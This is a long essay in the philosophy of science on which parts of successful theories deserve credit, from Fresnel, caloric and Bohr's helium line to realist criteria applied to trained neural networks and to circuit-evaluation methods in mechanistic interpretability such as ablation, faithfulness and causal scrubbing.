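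On this view, hindsight is unnecessary because later discoveries do not change which predictions follow from an equation. Votsis concedes that Fresnel and his contemporaries seem not to have noticed that the ether was idle, but he does not think this matters, because it was idle whether or not they noticed.

Votsis also uses the rule to predict that any more successful replacement for quantum mechanics will contain a bare version of its central equation, the Schrödinger equation, at least as a special case. The replacement will not contain the competing accounts of what the equation means, such as the idea that the universe divides into many worlds, unless new evidence supports one of them. Votsis admits that working out exactly how much interpretation quantum mechanics needs would be a "monumental" task.

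Peters objects that some successful science uses little mathematics. Molecular biologists, for example, predict how molecules interact from the way their shapes fit together. Stanford had raised a different problem for earlier realists who trusted equations. In the late nineteenth century Francis Galton proposed that each parent contributes a quarter of a person's inheritance, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back through the generations. His formula still predicts how traits average out over a freely breeding population, but geneticists do not think inheritance works by those fractions. Votsis could answer that the minimal reading of Galton's formula covers only the averages, and those have survived. That would save the rule, but the credited part would then contain very little about how inheritance works.

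### Getting out more than was put in

Peters argues that a criterion should apply to more than single predictions. Physicists can explain the jittering of pollen grains in water by treating atoms as tiny moving objects, and chemists can explain the proportions in which elements combine by treating atoms as units that join together. Neither explanation needs the claim that the same atoms do both. A rule applied to one derivation at a time would therefore never credit that claim, even though the claim connects much of physics and chemistry.

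To apply Peters's own rule, the user starts with a list of the theory's confirmed observations. The user credits a posit and adds it to the list if it entails more of the listed items than scientists needed to construct it. Each added posit can help others qualify, so the user repeats this step until no more do.

In Fresnel's theory, the list starts with particular observations of reflected and polarised light. The equations that cover these observations go in first, because each accounts for more cases than it took to formulate. The claim that light consists of transverse waves goes in next, because it unites several of those equations. Transverse waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. The ether stays out because it would add nothing confirmed. Peters notes that the ether would have qualified if experimenters had found that the measured speed of light depends on the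 direction in which the apparatus moves.

This is the right verdict on the ether, and a physicist could have reached it before anyone had a replacement theory. Caloric looks harder, because its supporters used one fluid to explain several effects of heat as well as the speed of sound. Peters's rule seems likely to credit the fluid unless a stricter count of what went into the theory excludes it.

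The counting is also difficult. Posits rarely entail observations without auxiliary assumptions, so the user has to evaluate whole clusters of claims. The result also depends on how the user divides the theory into statements. For example, "light consists of transverse waves" could be replaced with two statements, "angels exist" and "if angels exist, light consists of transverse waves". Together they entail everything the original did, but the cluster that unites the observations now includes a claim about angels. Peters acknowledges this kind of problem and replies that every other account of how evidence supports theories faces it too. Scientists usually agree on a natural way to state a theory, but the rule depends on that agreement.

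### Working backwards from the prediction

Vickers gives the most detailed procedure in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*. It requires a success too impressive to attribute to luck. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus is hot, because he believed it had shot out of Jupiter and later nearly hit the Earth. But "hot" covered such a wide range of temperatures that the prediction's success was not very surprising, so Vickers sees no reason to credit any part of Velikovsky's theory.

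Vickers also excludes ideas that inspired a scientist but didn't enter the derivation. Eighteenth-century lens makers combined two kinds of glass to remove the coloured fringes in telescopes, encouraged by the belief that the human eye removes them in a similar way. In fact, the brain corrects for them. But the lens makers designed their lenses using facts about how glass bends light, so the false belief gets no credit for the result. Peters doubts that this boundary is firm, because one can turn almost any inspiration into a premise by adding enough assumptions.

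With those exclusions made, the recipe has four steps.

1. Choose an impressive prediction whose derivation is not in dispute.
2. Begin with the last step, where several posits combine to give the prediction.
3. Reduce each of those posits to the weakest claim it implies that will still give the prediction together with the others.
4. Move back one step and do the same again, now aiming only at the reduced claims.

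Vickers illustrates the third step with a borrowed example about an overloaded lift. If someone predicts that the lift will not move because the load is 50 kg too heavy, the prediction needs only the claim that the load is too heavy.

Vickers considers the recipe incomplete. Any posit implies that things behave as if it were true, and this "as if" version would always be enough to derive the prediction. The recipe would then reduce every posit to a statement about appearances, so it needs another rule to exclude such versions.

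Vickers later pointed out that the order of the reductions can also matter. Suppose a lift stops working at 150 kg, and someone predicts that it will not move because Ann and Ben are inside and each weighs 80 kg. The prediction still follows if we reduce the claim about either Ann or Ben to "at least 70 kg". If we reduce both, the total is only guaranteed to reach 140 kg and the prediction no longer follows. We can therefore give up either exact weight but not both, and two people who start with different passengers will credit different claims.

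A case from optics shows how hard the third step can be. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff calculated the pattern that light forms after passing through an opening in a screen. He assumed that the light within the opening is the same as it would be without the screen. His predictions are extremely accurate, but modern computer calculations show that the assumption is badly wrong. A selective realist would expect some part of the assumption to be nearly true and enough to derive the predictions.

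The physicist Geoffrey Brooker seemed to have found a true working part of Kirchhoff's assumption. He rewrote the assumed light as an infinite series of component waves and showed that some of them make no difference far from the screen. But Vickers doubts that those components were part of what Kirchhoff posited. One can write a third of a car's weight as a half, minus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on, without any part of the car having negative weight. It therefore remains open whether the assumption contains a true working part.

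### Doing work without deserving belief

In 2017 Vickers argued that realists had taken on more than they needed to. They can answer a case like caloric by showing that the false posits do not deserve belief, without having to say which posits do.

Vickers allows that a posit can work without deserving belief, if it contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Suppose a doctor wrongly assumes that a patient has one particular cold virus, and correctly predicts how the symptoms will develop. The doctor reasoned from that assumption, but the prediction needed only the weaker claim that the patient had some cold virus or other, which was true. The success therefore gives no reason to believe that the patient had that particular virus.

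The word "solely" stops realists from dismissing a posit too easily. "Heat is a fluid" implies "heat is a fluid or X" for any X, so a realist could choose an X that gave the right prediction and declare the fluid unnecessary. Vickers rules this out because the fluid hypothesis did not lead to the prediction by way of an X that nobody had thought of.

This defence works better against Laudan's list of rejected theories than against Stanford's demand. A physicist who has removed the unnecessary details from a current theory still does not know which of the remaining claims to believe. There are fewer claims left to consider, though, and the physicist can make a falsifiable prediction that future scientists will drop the removed details.

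### Bohr's helium line under two rules

Helium that has lost one of its two electrons resembles hydrogen with twice the charge in its nucleus. In 1913 Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted the light it gives off. In outline, the derivation uses three posits:

1. The electron circles the nucleus, and only certain orbits are possible, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. If the nucleus has charge Z, an electron in orbit n has an energy of −13.6 Z²/n² electronvolts.
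3. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits light that carries away the difference in energy.

For helium, Z is 2, so a drop from n = 4 to n = 3 releases 54.4 × (1/9 − 1/16), or 2.64 electronvolts. Light of that energy is blue, with a wavelength of about 469 nanometres, and spectroscopists do find a line there.

| Claim | Lyons's rule | Vickers's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The electron travels in one of certain orbits | Credited | Not credited |
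| Only certain energies are possible | Credited | Credited |
| The light carries the difference in energy | Credited | Credited |

Lyons's rule credits the orbits because Bohr reasoned from them. Vickers's recipe does not, because the arithmetic uses only the list of energies and would give the same result if the number n labelled states of some unknown kind. Physicists later gave up the idea that electrons follow definite paths but kept the energy levels. Vickers's recipe therefore agrees with what physicists kept and dropped, and Bohr could have applied it in 1913 using only his own calculation.

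This verdict depends on where the derivation starts, however. Bohr obtained the energy formula by treating the electron as a charged body held in orbit by electrical attraction. If the derivation includes that calculation, the orbits contribute to it, and anyone who wants to remove them needs another way to derive the formula. One later reconstruction mentions orbits only where the theory has to agree with older physics. Two people could therefore follow the recipe correctly and still disagree about the orbits, because one started from the formula and the other from Bohr's calculation.

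### Four requirements for a usable criterion

These proposals and the objections to them suggest four requirements.

1. *A user can apply the criterion without hindsight.* The rules of Psillos, Lyons, Votsis, Peters and Vickers all satisfy this on paper. But it isn't enough that a posit's idleness follows from facts available at the time, as Votsis seems to allow. Someone deciding what to believe has to be able to work it out.

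2. *The criterion credits some posits and not others.* Kitcher's rule fails if Stanford is right that it leaves nothing credited. A rule that credited everything a scientist had in mind would fail in the opposite way, because it would give the same result as believing the whole theory.

3. *Different users reach the same verdict.* Psillos's test depends on what counts as available, Peters's on how someone has written out the theory, and Vickers's on where the derivation starts and which posit the user reduces first. Philosophers have mostly applied their own rules to cases they chose themselves. A proper check would give several people the same derivation, have them apply the rule separately, and compare the results.

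4. *The criterion has a record of correct verdicts on cases that its author did not use to design it.* Kitcher, Psillos, Votsis and Peters all discuss Fresnel, and everyone already knew that physicists had dropped the ether, so a correct verdict there is weak evidence. David Harker took more of a risk by proposing to credit whatever allows a theory to succeed where its rival fails, such as the small, heavy nucleus in Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom. Harker also stated what would count against the proposal: enough cases in which later scientists rejected the credited parts. Hricko, in *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, argues that four historical cases are of this kind.

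Vickers (2018), in *Quo Vadis Selective Scientific Realism?*, is more optimistic and defends the qualifications that realists have added to their criteria as independently motivated. That may be true of each qualification, but a rule revised to fit a difficult case gains little support from fitting it. Vickers's earlier paper lists twenty impressive or puzzling successes of this sort, from caloric to the theory of elementary particles, and these could serve as test cases for a rule fixed beforehand. Since the list consists largely of rejected theories, a rule that never credited anything would do very well on it, so the test would also need successful theories that have lasted.

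## From scientific theories to trained networks: what carries over

A trained network, like a scientific theory, makes successful predictions using internal parts that nobody can compare directly with the world. Some philosophers have therefore extended the no-miracles argument to networks. If the extension works, a network's success is evidence that its internal states match something in the world. The extension also raises the selective realist's difficulty of deciding which parts deserve credit for the success.

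### The no-miracles argument for AI

The simplest form of the no-miracles argument concerns a single theory. A roughly true theory would probably succeed and a badly wrong one would probably fail, so a theory that succeeds is probably roughly true. This reasoning ignores how common true theories were to begin with, which is a base-rate error, as Peter Lewis showed with his point about rare true theories. A realist could add the premise that true theories are common, but anti-realists deny this.

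Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann repaired the argument by considering a whole field of theories. Historians can count, at least roughly, what share of the theories in a field succeed. Call this share r. Let h be the chance that an accurate theory succeeds and l the chance that an inaccurate one does. The share of accurate theories in the field must then be

a = (r − l) / (h − l),

and the chance that a successful theory is accurate is ha/r.

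In 2024 Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel used this repair to build a version of the argument for AI, which Pizzochero and Ratti later restated and criticised in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026). Their numerical illustration sets h at 0.9, l at 0.1 and r at 0.3, so a is 0.25. In a field of 1,000 theories, 250 would be accurate. Of these, 225 would succeed, as would 75 of the 750 inaccurate theories. So 225 of the 300 successful theories, or 75%, would be accurate, even though most theories in the field fail.

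The repair supplies the missing base rate only if we already have values for h and l. Nobody can count these without knowing which theories are accurate, and small changes in l make a large difference. The table keeps h at 0.9.

| Theories that succeed (r) | Inaccurate theories that succeed (l) | Accurate theories in the field (a) | Successful theories that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
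| 30% | 20% | 14% | 43% |
| 30% | 25% | 8% | 23% |
| 15% | 10% | 6% | 38% |

Someone who suspects, as Laudan did, that inaccurate theories succeed fairly often can accept every step of the calculation and still reject the conclusion.

The AI version covers any predictive system that scientists use. It replaces "approximately true" with "accurately represents what it makes predictions about", since a network, like a map, can be accurate but does not consist of sentences that could be true. Counting r is harder for networks than for theories, because a survey of published systems would miss the ones that developers tried and dropped. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel claim only that the argument is as good as the original, not that it is sound, so a reader who finds it absurd for networks has a reason to doubt it for theories too.

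### AlphaFold 2 and the discovery of Neptune

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At the competition where it first appeared, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. A module called the Evoformer first compares the sequence with those of related proteins and estimates which amino acids lie close together. A second module then turns this estimate into positions in space.

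If the no-miracles argument is sound, AlphaFold 2 probably succeeds because it represents proteins accurately. The argument does not show which of its parts represent them. Rowbottom and his co-authors think the Evoformer represents contacts between amino acids, but they infer this from the system's design and not from the probability calculation, which would give the same result whichever stage held the accurate information. They also accept that nobody can yet say which statistical rules the system has learned.

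In their view, the original argument also supports only the predictive machinery as a whole. They illustrate this with Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune. To work out where to look, Le Verrier had to combine Newton's law of gravitation with observations of the known planets, estimates of their masses, a model that treated each planet as a point, and approximations for how planets disturb one another's orbits. He assumed that a single unseen planet caused the irregularities in Uranus's orbit and that it moved in the same plane as the Earth. He estimated its distance from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets, which puts the next planet about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Neptune is only about one and a half times as far, and the rule is not even approximately true in general.

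Even if this machinery was accurate overall, a selective realist can't tell from that whether to believe Newton's law, the Titius–Bode law or both. Judging the machinery as a whole protects the argument from awkward cases like the Titius–Bode law only because it doesn't identify any part that deserves belief. For the same reason, it doesn't help an interpretability researcher who wants to credit one attention head.

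### Success without aboutness

A representation is normally about something, as a map of Kent is about Kent even where it is wrong. Some philosophers hold that only agents with intentions can make one thing be about another, and they would deny that AlphaFold 2 represents anything. In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) therefore argue only for quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were about something. For example, the accuracy of GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather, would be evidence of internal structure that corresponds to the weather, whether or not that structure is about the weather. They consider this weaker conclusion more plausible, and think that selective realists and anti-realists can both accept it.

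The change makes little difference to causal credit, because ablation can show that a structure contributes to a forecast without anyone deciding whether the structure is about anything. It matters more for representational credit. One of the usual conditions for saying that a component represents something is that it could misrepresent that thing, which is impossible for a state that isn't about anything.

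Pizzochero and Ratti object that networks do not succeed in the way both versions of the argument require. Realists are usually impressed by a theory that predicts something it was not built to fit. To see how far networks do this, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small image network to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using slides from one Dutch hospital. They then showed it pairs of tissue patches from unseen slides, one cancerous and one healthy, and checked how often it gave the cancerous patch the higher score. It did so 98% of the time on slides from the same hospital and 94% of the time on slides from a second hospital, which prepares and stains tissue differently.

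Pizzochero and Ratti count a correct answer as a prediction only to the extent that the input contains patterns the network did not fit in training. They measure this as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the network's internal state for an input and its states for the most similar training examples. At the second hospital, the median distance was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones, so the network mostly succeeded where the new slides resembled the old. Distances were also low for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, on proteins that entered the database five years after its training data ended. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that training explains most of a network's success and that no miracle is left to explain. They do not extend this conclusion to Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight, because he constrained his theory with principles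 that did not come from the data.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel had an answer to objections of this kind, which they took from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin. The qualifying rounds at Wimbledon explain why the finalists are all great players, but not what makes any one of them great. Similarly, training explains how developers came to have a network that works, but not what about the trained network makes it work at a hospital whose slides it has never processed. The two sides may not disagree much, since Pizzochero and Ratti also treat the 94% as evidence that the network relies partly on features that both hospitals' slides share, though they don't think the result would otherwise be a miracle.

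For attributions, their point about opacity matters more. At the first hospital, the network could have relied on the tissue, the stain or both, and researchers could not tell which from its score there. The slides from the second hospital narrowed this down because the stain changed while the disease stayed the same. Researchers can learn more about what to credit from a test that varies one possible source of success than from a high success rate.

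### Doubts about whether networks represent anything

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval questions whether most networks are scientific representations. One account that Kieval considers lists five things scientists need before they can justifiably draw conclusions about the world from a model. Users of networks can supply some of them, such as suitable measurements and a view of which simplifications are tolerable. But the account also requires an interpretation of the model's parts. In an equation for a pendulum, one symbol stands for the length of the string and another for the strength of gravity. People who apply a general-purpose network to a scientific problem put in data and read off the answer, with no agreed way to say what the network's weights stand for.

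Others disagree, in opposite directions. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that these models do represent their targets, as highly idealised models. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, see the success of machine learning as a challenge to realism. If a system can predict as accurately as the data allow with no interpretable states between input and output, science seems able to predict without an account of what the world contains. They suggest that if Newton had applied machine learning to observations of the planets and compared the machine's internal states, he might have obtained hundreds of pages of numerical relationships but not the inverse-square law.

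In Kieval's view, probing and patching don't remove the difficulty, because they explain the network and not what it predicts. An attribution is meant to explain the network, so this is no objection to it, but it does count against treating an attribution as a discovery about proteins or the weather.

Kieval is more hopeful about networks whose designers built in knowledge of the subject. The designers of AlphaFold 2, for example, made its estimated distances follow the geometric rule that the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Kieval thinks such choices give scientists some reason to believe that what the network learned corresponds to real structure. Scientists can apply this standard without hindsight, but they would be crediting a constraint that people put in, not a component that training produced.

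### From predicted activations to a faithful explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the no-miracles argument twice. They first apply it to the network and conclude that its internal computations probably capture real structure. They call the ideal account of those computations the "ur-explanation". Then they apply the argument again to a researcher's own explanation of the network:

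1. The explanation implies what the activations at each layer should be, and the network's actual activations match.
2. The activations behave as representations when the researcher intervenes on them.
3. It would be a remarkable coincidence if explanations like this were routinely wrong.
4. So the explanation probably corresponds, at least approximately, to the ur-explanation.

The first step requires more than the faithfulness circuit researchers usually measure, which concerns only the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at every layer match the network's. They suggest that an account of how one network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, may meet this standard, and note that some other explanations fit less well.

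Drude's two cancelling errors show why the stronger standard is useful. Matching activations layer by layer can catch an error in the middle of an explanation even if a later error cancels its effect on the output, much as separate measurements of heat capacity revealed one of Drude's errors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi know about the base-rate error and refer readers to Dawid and Hartmann's repair. But that repair works only for a whole field of theories, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a conclusion about one explanation, so they repeat the error. Even if accurate explanations usually predict the activations and inaccurate ones usually don't, the chance that a particular successful explanation is accurate depends on how common accurate ones were among the candidates.

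Suppose an analyst tries 50 explanations, of which one is accurate, and uses a test that accurate explanations pass 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10% of the time. On average, 0.9 accurate explanations and 4.9 inaccurate ones will pass, so an explanation that passes has about a 16% chance of being accurate. With the same pass rates, the chance was 75% in the earlier example, where 25% of the candidates were accurate rather than 2%. Readers who see only the explanation that passed can't adjust for this, because they don't know about the other 49.

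A stricter test would help. If only one inaccurate explanation in 1,000 passed, the same calculation would give about 95%. Requiring an explanation to match every layer might be that strict, but errors in neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, so the analyst can't calculate the overall pass rate by multiplying the rates for each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi support using statistical hypothesis tests on circuits but concede that the significance levels researchers use may be much too weak. A 5% significance level limits how often a test gives a false positive, but an explanation that passes can still have more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

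The word "routinely" in their argument lets us read it, more plausibly, as a claim about mechanistic explanations as a group. It then depends on the same two figures as Dawid and Hartmann's repair: the share of all attempted explanations that pass, and how often inaccurate ones pass. Researchers can get some idea of the second figure by testing explanations they know to be wrong, such as circuits made of random components. Realists about scientific theories have no test as convenient. The first figure is harder to find because papers rarely report discarded attempts.

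Even then, the argument would support an explanation only as a whole. If an explanation names 26 heads and predicts the activations well, some of the 26 claims may have added nothing to that success. A selective realist would therefore still ask which parts of the explanation contributed to it. One explanation's success also doesn't rule out another that fits equally well, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique.

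### Removing a part and running the network again

Networks differ from theories in ways that matter for two questions. The first is Stanford's problem of how to tell which posits a success depended on. The second is whether those posits are accurate.

The difference between networks and theories that most eases Stanford's problem is that researchers can remove part of a network and see what changes. Historians can't take the ether out of Maxwell's thinking and see whether he still finds his equations, so they argue from texts, which leave room for disagreement about what he needed. A researcher can ablate a head in GPT-2 small and rerun the same sentence within seconds. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point. Researchers can therefore get a definite answer to whether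 an output would have changed if the head's activation had been its average value, without waiting for later research.

Ablation also avoids a problem with Kitcher's rule, which is that an intermediate result can stand in for almost any posit. The same problem would arise in a network if a researcher saved a late layer's activations from a normal run and restored them after ablating the earlier layers, which would then all look unnecessary. Standard ablation prevents this because it replaces a component's activations with zero or an average over many inputs, which doesn't normally contain the answer for the input in question. Psillos's conditions for excluding such replacements were hard to apply, whereas a researcher who ablates a component only has to state the replacement value.

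The test is for whether a component contributes to the network's behaviour. A component could pass it and still represent something inaccurately, just as Drude's value for the speed of electrons would have passed despite being wrong.

People who have a network's weights can also inspect them, though for most leading commercial models only the developer has them. The verdict on Bohr's orbits depended on where the derivation began, but a network's computation has a fixed beginning and end. A full record of the steps between them proves that a given input produces a given output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record is always available but typically isn't a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Access to the weights therefore eases Stanford's problem when people disagree about what the system did, but not when they disagree about how to describe it. The variables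 that would make the computation intelligible are usually not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

### Parts without stated content or fixed boundaries

Maxwell wrote down what he took the ether to be, so later physicists could say that he was wrong. A component of a network comes with no such statement. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. Ablation can help identify the vehicle, but to fix the content, a researcher also needs a theory of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have not agreed on whether this depends on the inputs that activate the state, the outputs it affects, or something else.

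Causal credit doesn't depend on this. For representational credit, a different problem replaces Stanford's: a researcher has to settle what a component is supposed to represent before asking whether it is accurate. Stanford's pessimism came from scientists who misjudged their own theories, and a network has no author whose convictions could mislead anyone. But a researcher who decides that a head represents truth is in much the same position as Maxwell, and may become just as sure of something the evidence doesn't require.

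Theories at least come in sentences, even if Peters's example of the angels shows that people can divide those sentences differently. A network's heads and neurons often don't match meaningful roles, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that redescribe activations as combinations of a large number of directions, only a few of them active at once. Williams and colleagues report that the same model yields more or fewer features, and finer or coarser ones, depending on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers lack a principled way to decide between the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the method also makes two theoretical assumptions, that features are rarely active and that the network encodes them linearly.

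Which parts of a network get credit can depend on the units chosen for testing. Suppose a behaviour depends on a single direction that draws equally on three heads. Ablating any one of the heads lowers the score by 15%, and ablating the direction lowers it by 45%. With a 20% threshold, an analyst who tests heads credits none of them, while one who tests directions credits this one, and both have applied the criterion correctly. This makes Stanford's problem worse, because the criterion doesn't determine what gets credit until someone fixes the units.

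Williams and colleagues think the best division depends on the researcher's purpose, so this would not alarm them. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. On this view, the two analysts don't contradict each other, but neither attribution is complete until the analyst states its units. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue more broadly that much recent work tries to explain AI systems piece by piece and fails to show how a trained system works as a whole.

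### Compensating parts and changing inputs

Deleting a premise from an argument, such as the energy formula from Bohr's derivation, doesn't change the other premises. But when part of a network is ablated, other parts can compensate within the same run, as backup heads do in language models. Ablation then understates what the ablated head normally does. Psillos's third condition, if applied to networks, would count such a head as inessential because an alternative was available all along.

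This problem is worse than any that Stanford's historians face, but a researcher can respond to it. She can ablate a head while holding the others at their normal values, so that they can't compensate. This measures what the head adds directly, but in an artificial state that the network would never reach by itself. She can also ablate several heads at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. And if a behaviour fails only when two heads are both missing, the measurements alone don't determine how to divide the credit between them, so she still has to decide.

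Credit also depends on the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a set of inputs, so an explanation can be faithful on one set and not on another. In the cancer network, for example, a component that responds to the first hospital's stain might help the network there but do nothing, or cause mistakes, at the second. Similarly, selective realists credit a posit only with the successes it helped to produce.

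People can gather more evidence about a network than they could about a theory like Fresnel's. His contemporaries had to build an apparatus for each new test, while a researcher can run a network on thousands of new sentences in an afternoon. Instead of Stanford's problem, she faces the sampling question of whether the inputs she tested are typical of those on which other people will rely on the attribution. Ordinary statistics can answer this for inputs of the same kind, but not for a new hospital or a new style of prompt until somebody collects examples.

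### No later theory to settle the matter

Historians can use general relativity to judge which of Newton's posits to keep, but researchers have no equivalent standard for networks. The weights of GPT-2 small have not changed since OpenAI released them in 2019, and training a new model produces a different set of weights rather than a corrected version of the old one. Some later researchers have re-examined old attributions with better methods, but they rely on the same kinds of test as the original researchers, so when the two disagree, we can't assume the later finding is correct.

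Stanford's charge of circularity is therefore much weaker for networks. A researcher who studies a network has no successor to take the answer from and must state the criterion in terms of tests on the network itself.

It is harder to check whether a criterion gives correct verdicts for networks than for scientific theories. Historians can look at which parts of a theory scientists credited at the time and compare them with the parts later scientists kept. For networks, the nearest substitute is to try the criterion on a network whose workings researchers already know, perhaps because they built it by hand. This avoids the problem of hindsight, but a criterion that works on a small, hand-built network may fail on a language model. Researchers can still test the consequences of an attribution on the language model itself. If an attention head produces a behaviour, ablating the head should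 disrupt that behaviour on untested sentences, and researchers can record how large a drop they expect before running them.

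## The criteria interpretability researchers use

Wang and colleagues published three criteria along with their indirect-object circuit in 2022. Later researchers have revised these criteria, built statistical tests around them, or proposed rules that also check what each component computes. All of these rules are set in advance, but each requires different decisions at that stage, and the same component can pass one rule and fail another.

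### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

The task is to complete sentences such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink, where "John" appears twice and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, filled them with random names, places and objects, and measured the difference between the two names' logits. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

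A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. The team argues that GPT-2 small does much the same with three main groups of attention heads. Duplicate token heads mark "John" as a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being confidently wrong.

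The team ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. The team picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation, called them backup name movers and added them to the circuit. They suspect that these heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

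### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For each score, the team ran some heads normally and replaced the output of every other head with an average. They averaged over sentences from the same template with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appeared twice. They left the MLPs intact.

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in a circuit C run normally, and let M be the whole model. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K also ablated.

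- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- *Minimality*: for each head v in C, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness criterion tests whether the circuit C includes the model's backup components. If C contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same parts from C and from the full model should reduce their performance equally. If C lacks a backup, some removals will ruin C's performance but not the full model's.

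The 26-head circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the model. The smaller circuit would therefore have ranked higher on faithfulness alone, even though it left out more of the heads involved.

Completeness must hold for every subset of the 26 heads. There are about 67 million subsets, so the team could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps for the full circuit and much larger ones for the smaller circuit. The team then used a program to build K one head at a time, making the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the model's original score, and similarly large ones for the smaller circuit. One subset with a large gap is enough to fail the criterion, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge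 that their circuit does not pass the hardest tests.

Searching harder makes minimality easier to meet, because a head needs to matter in only one subset. The team chose the subset K specially for some heads, and found that each of the 26 heads could change the score by at least 1% of the original score, which they considered enough. A 5% threshold might exclude some of the heads.

An analyst who adopts these criteria has to specify the sentences, the score, the units and the replacement values. The replacement values alone can determine the result. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 67 heads that keeps none of the model's performance when the replacements are averages over ordinary text. The formulas don't specify what counts as small or large, or how long to search for awkward subsets.

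The team also made a prediction that did not depend on those choices. If the model works by detecting repeats, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repeats, but not that these particular heads detect them.

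### What "complete" came to mean

Few researchers now test completeness as the 2022 formula requires. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls, as several earlier teams had done. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives this version as a formula. With ∅ for the model with everything ablated,

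faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. This takes much less compute, since it needs one ablation rather than a search through subsets. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "completeness test" to mean replacing everything *outside* the circuit, which is how Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness. Anyone who pre-registers a claim that a circuit is complete therefore has to register the formula for completeness too.

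The two normalised scores measure sufficiency and necessity, and they can favour different sets of components. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested, but the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large. Two analysts studying the same model could therefore credit very different numbers of connections if one wanted a small circuit and the other a self-sufficient one.

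### Causal scrubbing

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing that the analyst's explanation of what it does is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing that explanation as well.

The analyst first writes down a calculation simple enough for people to follow and proposes which part of the network carries out each step. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and the third is irrelevant. If so, A should be in an equivalent state whether the first number is 5 or 8. A program can therefore replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other, and the network should perform as well as before. For a component that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the program uses the activation from a randomly chosen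 input. It makes all the permitted replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. The team hypothesised that three heads send information to the output, and specified what each one checks. When they added an account of how two of the heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. Adding an account of the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The more the team specified, the more replacements the program made and the lower the score fell. A hypothesis that restated the whole network would permit no replacements and score 100%. A pass mark would therefore favour vague hypotheses unless the analyst also fixed how detailed the hypothesis has to be.

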